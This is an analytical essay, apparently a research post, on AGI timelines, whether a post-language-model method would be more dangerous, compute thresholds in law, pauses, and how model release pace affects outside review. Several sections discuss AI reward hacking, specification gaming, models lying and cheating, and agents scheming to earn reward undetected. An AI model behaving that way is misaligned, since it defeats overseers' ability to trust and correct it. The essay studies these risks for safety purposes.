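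The Brookings article comes closest to making the whole argument. It concludes that there is "still plenty of time" to make superintelligent AI safe, and repeats a remark attributed to the AI researcher Andrew Ng comparing worry about extinction from AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. But it also says that the problem must eventually be faced and that research on it should continue. Its main claim is that money and attention are limited, and that most of both should go to more urgent harms.

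Later results have weakened some of the article's evidence. In July 2025, Brookings said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents were finishing nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them.

In 2025, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum was even more confident, putting the chance of AGI by 2032 at well under 0.1%. The writer thought it "extremely unlikely" that a new method could go from conception to AGI within seven years, even if someone discovered it soon. The writer accepts the first three premises but, when challenged, declined to defend the fourth and said that how early to prepare was a separate question.

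### The survey of "three quarters of experts"

People who say that three quarters of AI experts doubt scaling are usually citing AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional body. In its survey, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

In *Report on the future of AI research*, Smith (2025) calls the survey's 475 respondents AI researchers, but about 20% were students. About 67% worked mainly in academia and only 19% in corporate research, which builds the largest models. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on AI with a physical body. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, the 76% is between 110 and 200 people, and they may have chosen the topic because they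 had strong views on it.

Some respondents to the AAAI survey would probably answer differently today, though nobody can say how many. AAAI ran it between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when models that reason at length were new and AI led almost none of the research at AI companies.

The wording also doesn't specify why scaling would fail. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates doubt that scaling will keep improving AI from doubt that those improvements will lead to general intelligence at all, which people often merge. A respondent with either doubt could have answered "very unlikely". The faster progress of 2026 is evidence against the first doubt, but much weaker evidence against the second.

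Most importantly, the question was not about timing, so someone could think that scaling alone will fail and still expect a new method to produce AGI within five years. The respondents also did not treat safety as something to postpone. When asked to choose, 77% put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. The survey supports the premise about language models, with the reservations above, but not the other three.

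### How long a replacement might take

In May 2026, the writer Scott Alexander replied to this argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new method, then estimates the wait using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer dates from 2017, and nine years have passed without an equally important advance, so by this rule we should expect to wait about nine more.

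We can derive the rule by assuming that today is a random moment in the gap between one great advance and the next. Suppose t years have passed since the last one. The next arrives within x years only if the whole gap is no longer than t + x years, which means that at least t/(t + x) of the gap is already behind us. A random moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap, so the chance of this is

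1 − t/(t + x) = x/(t + x)

With t = 9, the chance of another advance reaches 25% after three years and 50% after nine. If AGI needs an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, then t = 16 and the chance reaches 25% after about 5.3 years. He concludes that even people who think AGI needs a new method should put the chance of discovering one within three to five years at 25%, and that is about when many believers in language models expect AGI.

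The same rule allows for very long waits. With t = 9, there is a 25% chance that the next advance takes more than 27 years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 81. Alexander has good grounds for rejecting the claim that a replacement is certainly far off, but his own method implies a substantial chance that it is.

### Problems with the calculation

Alexander lists several landmarks on the way to current models, and the rule gives very different results depending on which one serves as the starting date.

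| Last advance as important as the one AGI needs | Years since | 25% chance after | 50% chance after | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning before answering, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 38% |
| Neural networks with several layers, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |

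The rule doesn't specify which row to use. LeCun expects the answer to lie within deep learning, which suggests 2017, while Marcus wants to add something from outside it, which suggests 2010 or earlier. People also recognise landmarks only afterwards. Byrnes points out that researchers have worked on many other approaches for years without attracting attention. If one of those is right, it has already been discovered and only needs to be developed.

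Alexander's estimate of 25% depends less on his use of Lindy's Law than on his choice of date. If great advances instead came at random, once every nine years on average, the chance of one within three years would be similar, at 28%.

AGI may need more than one new idea. If it needs two, each as hard to find as the transformer, and researchers look for both at once, the chance of having both is the square of the chance of having one. That chance is 6% after three years, 25% after nine, and 50% after nearly 22. If researchers can't start on one until they have the other, the wait is longer. Researchers could also find an idea as important as the transformer that doesn't supply the missing ability.

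Researchers find the easiest ideas first, so the next method could be harder to find than the last. Alexander replies that fields also gain researchers, that the two effects usually cancel out, and that AI's own contribution will speed up progress. But his list of advances doesn't show a steady pace. The 1967 and 2010 advances are 43 years apart, while deep learning and the transformer are only seven years apart.

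Having more researchers also helps only if the new ones look for new methods. Alexander himself says that the leading companies won't risk pursuing other approaches while language models keep improving. The AI researcher François Chollet goes further, claiming that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, connects this claim with the industry's overindulgence in language models. Nobody can check what would have happened otherwise, but the focus on language models could plausibly have slowed the search for new methods.

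Counting effort instead of years shows the size of this effect. If work on new methods runs at twice its past rate, the 25% point for t = 9 falls from three years to a year and a half. At half the past rate, it rises to six years. AI agents could raise the rate by testing ideas quickly, though in Epoch AI's experiment they were poor at inventing a training method themselves.

Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and the release of ChatGPT. Alexander thinks that most of that time was spent scaling up, and that a company that found a better method in 2030 could run it with enormous amounts of compute almost immediately. That is a good reason to expect a shorter delay, since the data centres, software tools and engineers now exist. But a new method might run badly on today's chips, or need data that nobody has collected, such as records of AI acting in the physical world.

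ChatGPT is also the wrong endpoint for this estimate, because it couldn't do AI research. Nine years after the transformer, no language model can do all of it. The Forum writer dates the invention of backpropagation, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights, to 1970 and counts about four decades from idea to breakthrough. Byrnes replies that language models went from a paper or two in 2018 to excellent exam results in seven years, with far fewer resources than a new method would have today. Neither example is enough to predict how long a new method would take.

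With t = 9, the chance that someone finds and develops a replacement within ten years is 50% if development takes one year and 36% if it takes five.

### Whether a wall would cost only months

Alexander's boldest claim is that even a complete halt in language-model progress would hardly matter. If scaling stopped producing gains, he expects "a few months of confusion" while companies try the proposals they already have, before progress resumes.

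A somewhat similar shift happened around 2024, when, according to Brookings, companies recognised that larger training runs were bringing diminishing returns and turned to letting models reason for longer. The switch worked quickly. OpenAI's o1 scored far higher than GPT-4o with roughly the same pretraining loss. But o1 was still a language model, and the technique was added to the old method, which would be harder to replace.

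Alexander's waiting-time rule also gives little support to a delay of only months. With t = 9, the chance of finding an advance as important as the transformer within six months is about 5%. He could answer that companies have hardly looked for new methods and would look much harder if scaling stopped working. But that search could succeed within months only if a suitable method already existed. LeCun has one of the best-known candidates, and in 2024 he thought it would take at least a decade to reach human-level AI that way. Inventors can be too pessimistic, though. Wilbur Wright flew two years after he had thought people were fifty years from flying.

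Funding might also disappear when companies needed it most. In June 2026 LeCun warned of a "big bubble explosion" unless AI companies raise their prices (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). If scaling stopped producing progress, investors would have a reason to leave. LeCun was raising $1 billion for his own approach at the time, which shows that investors will fund alternatives during a boom, but not that they would after a crash.

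Progress may also never visibly stall. If language models lack one necessary ability while improving at everything else, their scores and sales will keep rising, and companies will have little reason to change their approach. The gap could last for years. "Months" is possible if the right method already exists and needs only compute, but it is a poor central estimate.

### The odds over the next few years

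The argument does lower the odds of danger from self-improving AI very soon. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 50% chance of being able to do all AI research within three years if current methods are good enough, but is 75% confident that they aren't. Current methods then contribute only 12.5% to the overall chance. Using t = 9 and one year for development, the chance of a replacement within three years is 18%. Counting that only in the 75% of cases where current methods fall short brings the total to about 26%. If development takes five years, a method nobody has found yet can't arrive in time, and the total stays at 12.5%.

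The reduction is smaller over ten years. If the forecaster would give current methods an 80% chance over that period, the same doubts lower the total to between 47% and 58%. Scepticism about language models is therefore a good reason to discount forecasts for 2027 or 2028 that extend current trends, but a much weaker reason to be relaxed about the 2030s.

### Time until danger and time to prepare

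Whether a distant danger can wait depends on how long it takes to prepare. A danger ten years away is already urgent if preparation takes fifteen. The Brookings article concludes that there is plenty of time without estimating how long preparation would take.

Nobody has a good estimate of how long it would take to make AI safe, but there are signs that it would take a long time. The AAAI report says that current approaches to alignment (getting AI to do what people really want) tend to be "extremely brittle", and questions whether any of them is the right way to proceed. It also says that most scientists are pessimistic about making AI factual and trustworthy in the near future. Sceptics who cite the report's 76% figure should take these findings into account too.

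LeCun's comparison with aircraft has the same difficulty. According to 박, he said in Seoul that developing AI would be safer than building jets, given proper safety standards. That may be true, but people have to write and test those standards first, which is a large part of what those who are concerned are asking for.

Even if we grant the sceptics that AGI needs two advances, each as important as deep learning, and another five years of development, the waiting-time rule gives about a 6% chance that it arrives before ten years of preparation are finished. If preparation takes twenty years, the chance is 23%. These are the odds of powerful AI arriving early, not of a catastrophe, which would also require something to go wrong. But people prepare for serious dangers at lower odds than these. Byrnes gives the example of nuclear terrorism, which governments work to prevent without knowing whether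 any terrorist is trying to get a weapon.

Waiting to prepare until a new method begins to produce impressive results may leave little time. Byrnes guesses that AGI would arrive within two years of a new method clearly outperforming language models. His guess rests on his unusual view that AGI will need less compute than today's models. But even five years' warning would be too short for preparations that take ten years.

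A better argument is that some kinds of preparation should wait. If a different method replaces language models, years of safety research on language models could be wasted, and researchers can't test a system that nobody has invented. The money for that research might do more good against fraud or cyberattacks today. These are sensible reasons to spend less on work tied to one design, and they fit the Brookings article's point about limited resources. They don't apply to work that would be useful whatever the method, such as securing computer systems or deciding who outside a company may inspect its most capable AI.

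## Whether AI built by a different method would be more dangerous

Suppose language models never become able to do everything human researchers do, but a different method later produces AI that can. People would have more time to prepare, but some of their preparations might not suit the new AI. Steven Byrnes, who expects this to happen, thinks such an AI would be harder to control than a language model of the same ability and could appear with very little warning.

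### Byrnes's six categories

In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes (2023) describes six categories of AI that might transform the world, labeled A to F and ordered roughly from most to least like today's models. A and B are language models, and A needs little more than extra scale. C is a broad group of designs one step further away. D still uses deep neural networks, while E covers learning systems that don't, such as the human brain. F is so remote that he gives it almost no weight.

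He thinks E is the most likely, and suspects he is the only full-time researcher on catastrophic AI risk who does. But the choice between D and E matters little to him, because his main worry is how developers will train the AI. He expects model-based reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns how the world works and then plans whatever actions will earn it the most reward. Such an AI could belong to C, D or E.

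If he believed that category A was enough, he would be "slightly less concerned" about AI than he is now. That difference already takes everything into account, including the extra years that a new method would give people to prepare.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Byrnes has this preference because language models get most of their ability in pretraining, by imitating what people have written. He argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) that models pick up human habits and values along with human abilities, so a model that acts kindly usually has no hidden plan.

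An AI that learned only from reward wouldn't imitate people in this way. If it watched a man queue for ice cream, it would learn that queuing leads to ice cream. It would join the queue only if it wanted ice cream and had no easier way to get it. Nothing it had seen would make it care about the queue's rules or the people in it.

Byrnes uses invented numbers for a difficult proof to illustrate how much of language models' ability comes from imitation. In his example, an untrained model has a 10^−50 chance of writing the proof correctly. Pretraining raises the chance to 0.1%, training on ratings of its answers raises it to 1%, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks raises it to 30%. Pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten, or 95% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale.

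The later stages of training can undo some of the benefit. Training on ratings favours behaviour that looks good, so it can't separate a model that behaves well from one that will cheat once it has something to gain by it. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks favours whatever succeeds, including cheating that the checker misses. Byrnes cites users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier models.

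Leading companies already rely more on reinforcement learning than they used to, which makes the contrast between language models and their possible successors less sharp. The shift roughly coincided with the faster progress that Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes. If language models learn to do all AI research through much more of this training, they may lose much of the safety that came from imitation. Byrnes accepts this, so his preference for language models is strongest for those from before 2025.

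Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced AI that learned by imitation would probably not cause human extinction, and they answer six arguments that it would. This supports one half of the comparison, the safety of imitation learning, but doesn't show that reinforcement learning is dangerous.

Some prominent researchers also expect reinforcement learning agents to dominate future AI, but think they already know roughly how to make them safe. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes argues that they don't, and he has made the same criticism of LeCun's proposed design. Developers usually reward an agent for a result, such as winning a game, or for behaviour that resembles examples labelled as good. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes objects to both because an agent that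 deceives people without being caught can earn just as much reward as an honest one.

He thinks a better reward function could exist, because the human brain's own reward system makes most people care about others. Nobody knows how to write one for a machine, though he is working on the problem. His argument is mostly theoretical, since nobody has built the AI he has in mind. The cheating of today's reasoning models is evidence that rewarding results encourages cheating, but not that an agent trained this way would be indifferent to whether people live or die.

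### From unimpressive to superhuman

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. His evidence is that the instructions for building a human brain fit into a small genome, and that people invented farming, computers and rockets with the same basic brain design. On his view, an AI with this core could learn a new job as a person does, without a research project to train it for that job.

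He expects unusually fast progress once the new method does anything that looks like general intelligence. He thinks superhuman AI would then need 0 to 30 more person-years of research, whereas the scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions for the same step. He expects this step to take between zero and two years of calendar time.

Copying people brings a language model to roughly human level quickly, but offers no obvious way to go much further. A system that learns for itself is harder to bring to human level, but there is no reason for its progress to stop there. Byrnes compares such a system to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Its developers worked hard to reach the level of a skilled person but, in his view, did very little more to go far beyond it.

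A jump of this kind wouldn't require recursive self-improvement. The new AI could also improve itself, but Byrnes thinks that would only shorten an already short period. He expects that a small group could do the work, and that its AI would attract little notice because language models would remain more useful until shortly before the jump. The developers might still be testing it when it became superhuman, before they had used it for any real work. He guesses that this will happen 5 to 25 years after 2025.

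### Chips already built

The jump could be larger because the chips for it already exist. Language models improved partly because companies built bigger data centres for each generation, which took years. If a new method needed less compute, its inventors could immediately use far more than it needed by running it in data centres built for other purposes. This surplus compute is called an overhang.

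Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to 16 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, were running at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million, so most of the computing power was outside these three companies.

The number of AIs those chips could run depends on how many chips each AI needs. Byrnes thinks a human brain does less computation per second than one good chip, and is almost certain that it holds less in memory than 1,000 chips do. 16 million chips could run 16 million AIs of human ability if each needed one H100, or 16,000 if each needed 1,000 chips, which is still several times the research staff of a leading AI company. Byrnes thinks the lower requirement is more likely and expects there to be enough chips for hundreds of millions of these AIs.

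He expects training to need little compute too, about a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 operations, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10^22. A company that can already do a training run of 10^26 operations could use 5,000 times as much compute as the new method would need.

### Doubts about a sudden jump

Replying to *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt objects that people would build worse versions of the new method first. The first versions to match human experts might need 1,000 times as much compute as the brain uses in a lifetime. Large companies would then reach that level before small groups, and would probably combine the new method with language models. Greenblatt expects someone to automate much of AI research using a large cluster of chips more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman AI on a gaming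 chip. These early versions would use up part of the overhang and give some warning.

Greenblatt also thinks the AlphaZero comparison exaggerates how easily AI passes human level. He estimates that going from a skilled Go player to far above the best human took about 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general, he expects slower gains around top human level, at about 1.2 standard deviations (a measure of how far someone is above average) for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the climb he describes in Go, which is 5.5 standard deviations, would take almost 40,000 times as much compute.

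Whether existing chips could cover such an increase depends on how efficient the method is when it first works. If it needs 2 × 10^22 operations to match a skilled person, a 40,000-fold increase would take about 8 × 10^26. The largest companies could probably manage this soon, but a small group couldn't. If the method needs 10^26 operations to reach that level, even the 30-fold increase would require a run of 3 × 10^27, and companies might have to build more data centres first.

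One clever idea may not be enough, either. Another reader points out that evolution built the brain in small steps, each of which had to be useful, so the brain might depend on something like 20 separate innovations. Researchers could then spend years with AI that was very expensive or no more capable than an unskilled worker. Greenblatt adds that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a language model, yet today's models took many years of work.

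Byrnes answers that an AI with only some of the pieces would do nothing that language models couldn't already do, so it would seem unimpressive until it was nearly finished. That is possible, but it assumes the last few pieces are easy to find, so his upper limit of two years looks too confident. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* considers a jump within days or hours improbable, but that is much faster than Byrnes's limit. A transition of a year or two would still be short compared with the time governments usually take to write and enforce new rules.

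### Reasons to worry less about a new method

The strongest reason for optimism is extra time. If the new method is 10 or 20 years away, researchers could learn much more about controlling AI, and governments could build new institutions. Byrnes himself thinks safety research is making "slow but steady progress". But people would have to use the time, and they might lose interest if language models seemed to have been a false alarm.

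The new method might also be easier to control. Marcus's proposal to combine neural networks with explicit rules could let people read some of what the AI relies on, although nobody has shown that such a system would be both powerful and readable. When a reader suggested that an unknown design had a good chance of being controllable, Byrnes replied that he was comparing language models only with brain-like AI. His claim that the next method will be worse therefore depends on his prediction that it will be brain-like.

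Today's models could help with the preparation by writing test software, finding security flaws and running safety experiments. Byrnes compares them to search engines and programming tools, which seems to underrate them given METR's findings at Anthropic. In 2025 he also doubted that language models would discover the next method by themselves, and used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, as an example of how long a discovery can take. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026. This makes it harder to rule out that AI could invent a new kind of AI, though it doesn't show that it can. Better tools also help anyone looking for the dangerous method, so they might shorten the extra time as well as make it more useful.

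If AI built by the new method were twice as likely to cause a catastrophe as a language model of equal ability, the extra years would have to halve that risk to make the two futures equally dangerous. Nobody can measure either number today, so Byrnes's "slightly" is about as strong a claim as the evidence can support.

### Which safety research would carry over

Some current safety research depends on features that only language models have, while other work applies to almost any AI that pursues goals.

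| Safety work | What it relies on | Would it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a model's written reasoning | AI that works through problems in words | Only if the new AI does the same |
| Drawing out good behaviour with ratings or written principles | Pretraining on human text | Probably not without that pretraining |
| Studying the activity inside a network | Access to the network and some understanding of its design | Partly, if the new AI is a deep neural network |
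| Preventing AI from exploiting badly chosen rewards | AI trained by reward | Yes |
| Sandboxes, computer security and incident reporting | Very little about the AI's design | Yes, though a more capable AI would be harder to contain |

Byrnes's *The technical alignment problem* describes two general problems that research on rewards addresses. In specification gaming, the reward fails to capture what people want. For example, a program meant to play Tetris paused the game forever so that it couldn't lose. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is right, but the AI learns a different goal that happens to earn the same reward in training. Both problems could arise in almost any AI trained by reward.

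Sceptics doubt that anyone can do useful safety research on AI that doesn't exist yet. They compare it to studying airship safety before the aeroplane was invented, since knowing how to handle hydrogen doesn't make aeroplanes safer. Their main example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and others developed much of their theory before deep learning became the dominant approach to AI around 2012. Critics say the institute never properly revised that theory for the systems people actually built.

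The criticism has some merit. In the 2010s, many safety researchers worried about an AI that would follow instructions literally, like a genie in a story, with disastrous results. Language models turned out to be quite good at understanding what people mean, and by Byrnes's account, the old worry became almost a joke.

But the theory failed to fit language models mainly because it described agents that maximise a reward, while language models learned by imitation. Once developers began using much more reinforcement learning, models again found ways to score well without doing what anyone wanted. If the next method relies on reward even more heavily, some research from before 2012 could be more useful than recent work on how chatbots behave, because its assumptions may better match how developers train the new AI.

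This favours dividing the effort. Research on written reasoning is worthwhile because language models are in use now and might be enough after all. Research on rewards helps whether or not they are enough. Byrnes also wants researchers to develop tests and secure sandboxes before the new method looks important, because on his timetable there would be no time to do so afterwards.

### Compute thresholds in law

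Several laws require extra scrutiny of AI models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including later training such as reinforcement learning, and applies its strictest duties only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26.

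Lawmakers chose compute because developers can estimate it before training a model and because it used to be a fair guide to ability. But in early December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Many took far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the company's figure includes reinforcement learning, so it is comparable with California's.

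Many of the year's best models therefore fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic would still be covered if one of its models exceeded the threshold, and Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, thinks its largest ones probably did. The law would then require the company to publish a safety framework, but not a separate report for each smaller model. The EU's lower threshold probably still covers most of these models, since a model would have to use less than 10^25 operations to fall below it.

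That margin may not last. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 10-fold a year, the highest estimate of algorithmic progress, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 a year from now. At the lower estimate of 3.5-fold a year, the same drop would take about 22 months. The most capable models might still exceed the thresholds, because companies can use the compute they save for larger runs, but models as dangerous as today's best would drop below them.

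A new method could make the thresholds almost irrelevant. Another reply to *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that a human brain does about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, and that this much computing cost around $200,000 in 2025.

| Training compute, in operations | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10^22 | Byrnes's guess for human-level AI built by a new method |
| 3 × 10^23 | A rough estimate for a human brain over a lifetime |
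| 10^25 | The EU threshold |
| 2 × 10^25 | GPT-4 |
| Below 10^26 | Most Claude models released in 2026 |
| 10^26 | The California and New York thresholds |

If Byrnes is right, human-level AI could take 500 times less compute than the EU threshold and 5,000 times less than the American ones. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train it, many of them far too small to meet California's revenue test. Greenblatt's objection applies here too, since a first version that was 1,000 times less efficient than the brain would use about 3 × 10^26 operations and exceed every threshold. The laws would then cover the first developer but not later ones as the method improved.

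Lawmakers can make regulation less dependent on compute. The European Commission can already designate a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, even if it is below the compute threshold. That works for a capable model that regulators know about, but it would do little about a small group whose AI went from unimpressive to superhuman before anyone outside had tested it.

backslashN sees the same problem for international agreements that would slow AI by monitoring large data centres. If dangerous training runs can fit into smaller, unmonitored ones, secret projects become easier and an agreement can't safely last as long. Nesov's reply is that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need, which Anthropic's statement doesn't reveal.

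### Whether a pause could speed up the missing method

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute campaigned for a pause in training the largest AI models. Byrnes thought such a pause was probably good if transformative AI would belong to category A or B, perhaps good for category C, and probably counterproductive for anything beyond C.

He reasons that if the missing ingredient is a better algorithm, larger training runs distract from finding it. A pause would free researchers and money for work on new methods. Reaching the cutting edge would also cost less, so more groups would compete, and they would have to compete on ideas because none could win with a bigger model.

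He also lists reasons a pause might slow the search. AI assistants would stop improving, companies would have less profit to spend on research, and researchers may only be able to see the value of some ideas in very large training runs. He thinks the first set of effects is probably stronger, but says he doesn't "have great confidence".

One reader replied that language models speed up all research, including the search for their replacement, so pausing them should slow that search. Byrnes rated AI assistants as no more important than ordinary programming tools, which was reasonable in 2023 but is much less so now that AI writes most of Anthropic's code. However, researchers would keep their current assistants during a pause on larger models, so the pause would prevent only the further speed-up from better ones.

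A pause may free up little compute. If OpenAI's division in 2024 was typical, about 90% of research compute goes to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Moving that 10% to experiments would increase the compute for experiments by a ninth, which raises research effort by only about 5% in Greenblatt's formula. The backfire that Byrnes fears would then have to come mainly from researchers changing what they work on.

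A pause could also cover experiments. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress comes from better methods, which require compute for experiments, among other things. A limit on all research compute, such as the one Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would therefore avoid much of the problem inside the large companies. It wouldn't reach a group that needed only ten chips, which Byrnes considers nearly impossible to track.

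If nothing alarming happened, people might remember a pause as an overreaction and resist the next one. But governments and companies would have learned how to carry out a pause, which could help if a more dangerous method appeared. The reader who defended the pause thought it would keep its reputation if its organisers said in advance what safety research it was meant to produce.

Byrnes would rather slow the search for new methods directly, by persuading researchers not to publish ideas that might lead to transformative AI and asking their managers not to base pay and promotion on publications. He expects this to gain only a little time. It would also make preparation harder, because outside safety researchers can't study a method its inventors keep secret.

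## How the rate of model releases affects oversight

Secrecy also makes today's language models harder to oversee, because a company's staff may use a model for months before the public can. Outside testers might benefit more from rarer releases or from more frequent ones, depending on how fast AI improves, how often companies release models now, and how quickly outsiders can review them.

### Growth, releases and reviews

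By Epoch AI's estimate, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If a company improved at that pace and released six equally spaced models a year, each would score about 2.3 points more than the last. With three releases a year, each step would be about 4.7 points. The general rule is

step between releases = yearly progress ÷ releases per year

Halving the number of releases doubles each step and leaves the year's progress unchanged.

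| Releases per year | Months between releases | Step at 14 points a year | Step at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 14 |

The last column matters because METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. If a company's rate of progress doubles and it still releases a model every four months, the improvement between releases also doubles, just as it would if the company released half as often at its old rate of progress. Testers may then feel that models are coming out too fast even though the schedule hasn't changed.

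The rule assumes that the release schedule doesn't affect the pace of research. But fewer releases could slow research by bringing in less money for chips. They could also speed it up by freeing the staff and chips that launches use.

The number of outside reviews depends on how many staff are available and whether companies give them access. METR's study of Anthropic took two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. It examined the whole company rather than one model, but it gives an idea of how much work a thorough review takes. If every release needed a study of that size, a company with five releases a year would keep one team busy for 55 weeks, so the team would fall behind. Covering three such companies would take just over three teams, or about eight people. The industry could easily pay for that, so money needn't limit outside review.

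### How far AI moves during a review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how long a review can take. The company published it on 14 August, and it covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR's review of the section on automated research appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the cut-off date. On the ECI trend, the progress in that time would be

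14 × 113/365 ≈ 4.3 points

At double the pace, AI could improve by about 8.7 points on the AECI before outsiders finished a review. That is nearly as much as the roughly 10-point improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Anthropic published its own report after 30 days, and METR's review came out 83 days later. For some models the true lag was longer than 113 days, because the lag starts when the company first uses a model, and staff may have been using some of them well before 15 July.

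METR found that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible, because an early warning should come before serious danger. But the warning loses much of its value if it takes sixteen weeks to arrive. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. According to Cotra, by the week of METR's review the company had stated in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

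A less thorough review of the same report was not much faster. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the risk that a model might pursue aims its developers didn't intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". It came out on 20 October, 97 days after the cut-off date. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

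Both METR reviews began with a report that was already a month out of date when published. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this delay would once have seemed fine but now "seems like quite a while". Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote.

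Releasing models less often would help with part of this problem. If a company releases a model every two and a half months, at least one newer model will be out by the time a 113-day review is finished. With four months between releases, the reviewers would finish about a week before the next one. But the company's research would progress just as fast, and its staff could already be using something much more capable.

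### Whether releases have become more frequent

Companies also release small, cheap and specialised models, so a count of launches is a poor measure of how often their best model changes. The table includes only general-purpose models that were among their company's most capable when they came out. It leaves out minor updates, such as Claude Opus 4.1, and coding versions, such as GPT-5.3-Codex.

| Company | Models | Months between them |
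|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 3 (March 2024), 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), Opus 4 (May 2025), Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3, 8, 3, 4, 2, 3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023), GPT-4o (May 2024), o1 (December 2024), o3 (April 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 14, 7, 4, 4, 4 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024), 2.5 Pro (March 2025), 3 Pro (November 2025) | 13, 8 |

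OpenAI's intervals shortened from more than a year to four months and then stayed there. Google's also shortened, but two intervals are too few to establish a trend. Anthropic's average fell from nearly five months for the first three intervals to three months for the next three. The fall would be smaller if the table included the October 2024 update to 3.5 Sonnet.

The average time between Anthropic's later releases depends on which models we count. The company released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 5.5 in late September, with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in between, for an average gap of about two and a half months. But Opus 4.8 scored only one ECI point more than Opus 4.7, and without it the average is nearly four months. Claude Mythos Preview is also hard to classify as a release, because Anthropic gave it only to about 50 partner organisations.

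Releases have become more frequent since 2023 and 2024, clearly at OpenAI and modestly at Anthropic. It is less clear that intervals have kept shrinking since mid-2025. Outside testers could still have a harder job, because faster progress makes each new model a bigger advance over the last even when the intervals stay the same.

### The case for frequent small releases

OpenAI has long defended iterative deployment, a policy of releasing AI in small steps so that society can learn from each one.

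1. A company releases a model that is only slightly more capable than its last one.
2. Users and outside researchers find faults that the company's own tests missed.
3. Because the step was small, the faults do limited harm, and the company can correct them before its next release.
4. Most of what people learned about this model also applies to the next one, so testers don't have to start again.

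Outsiders learned from the release of Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's tests of independent work could no longer show what the model was unable to do, because it scored close to the maximum on most of them. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. It had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

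METR found this evidence inadequate and would probably have rejected the conclusion on that basis alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the release. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so.

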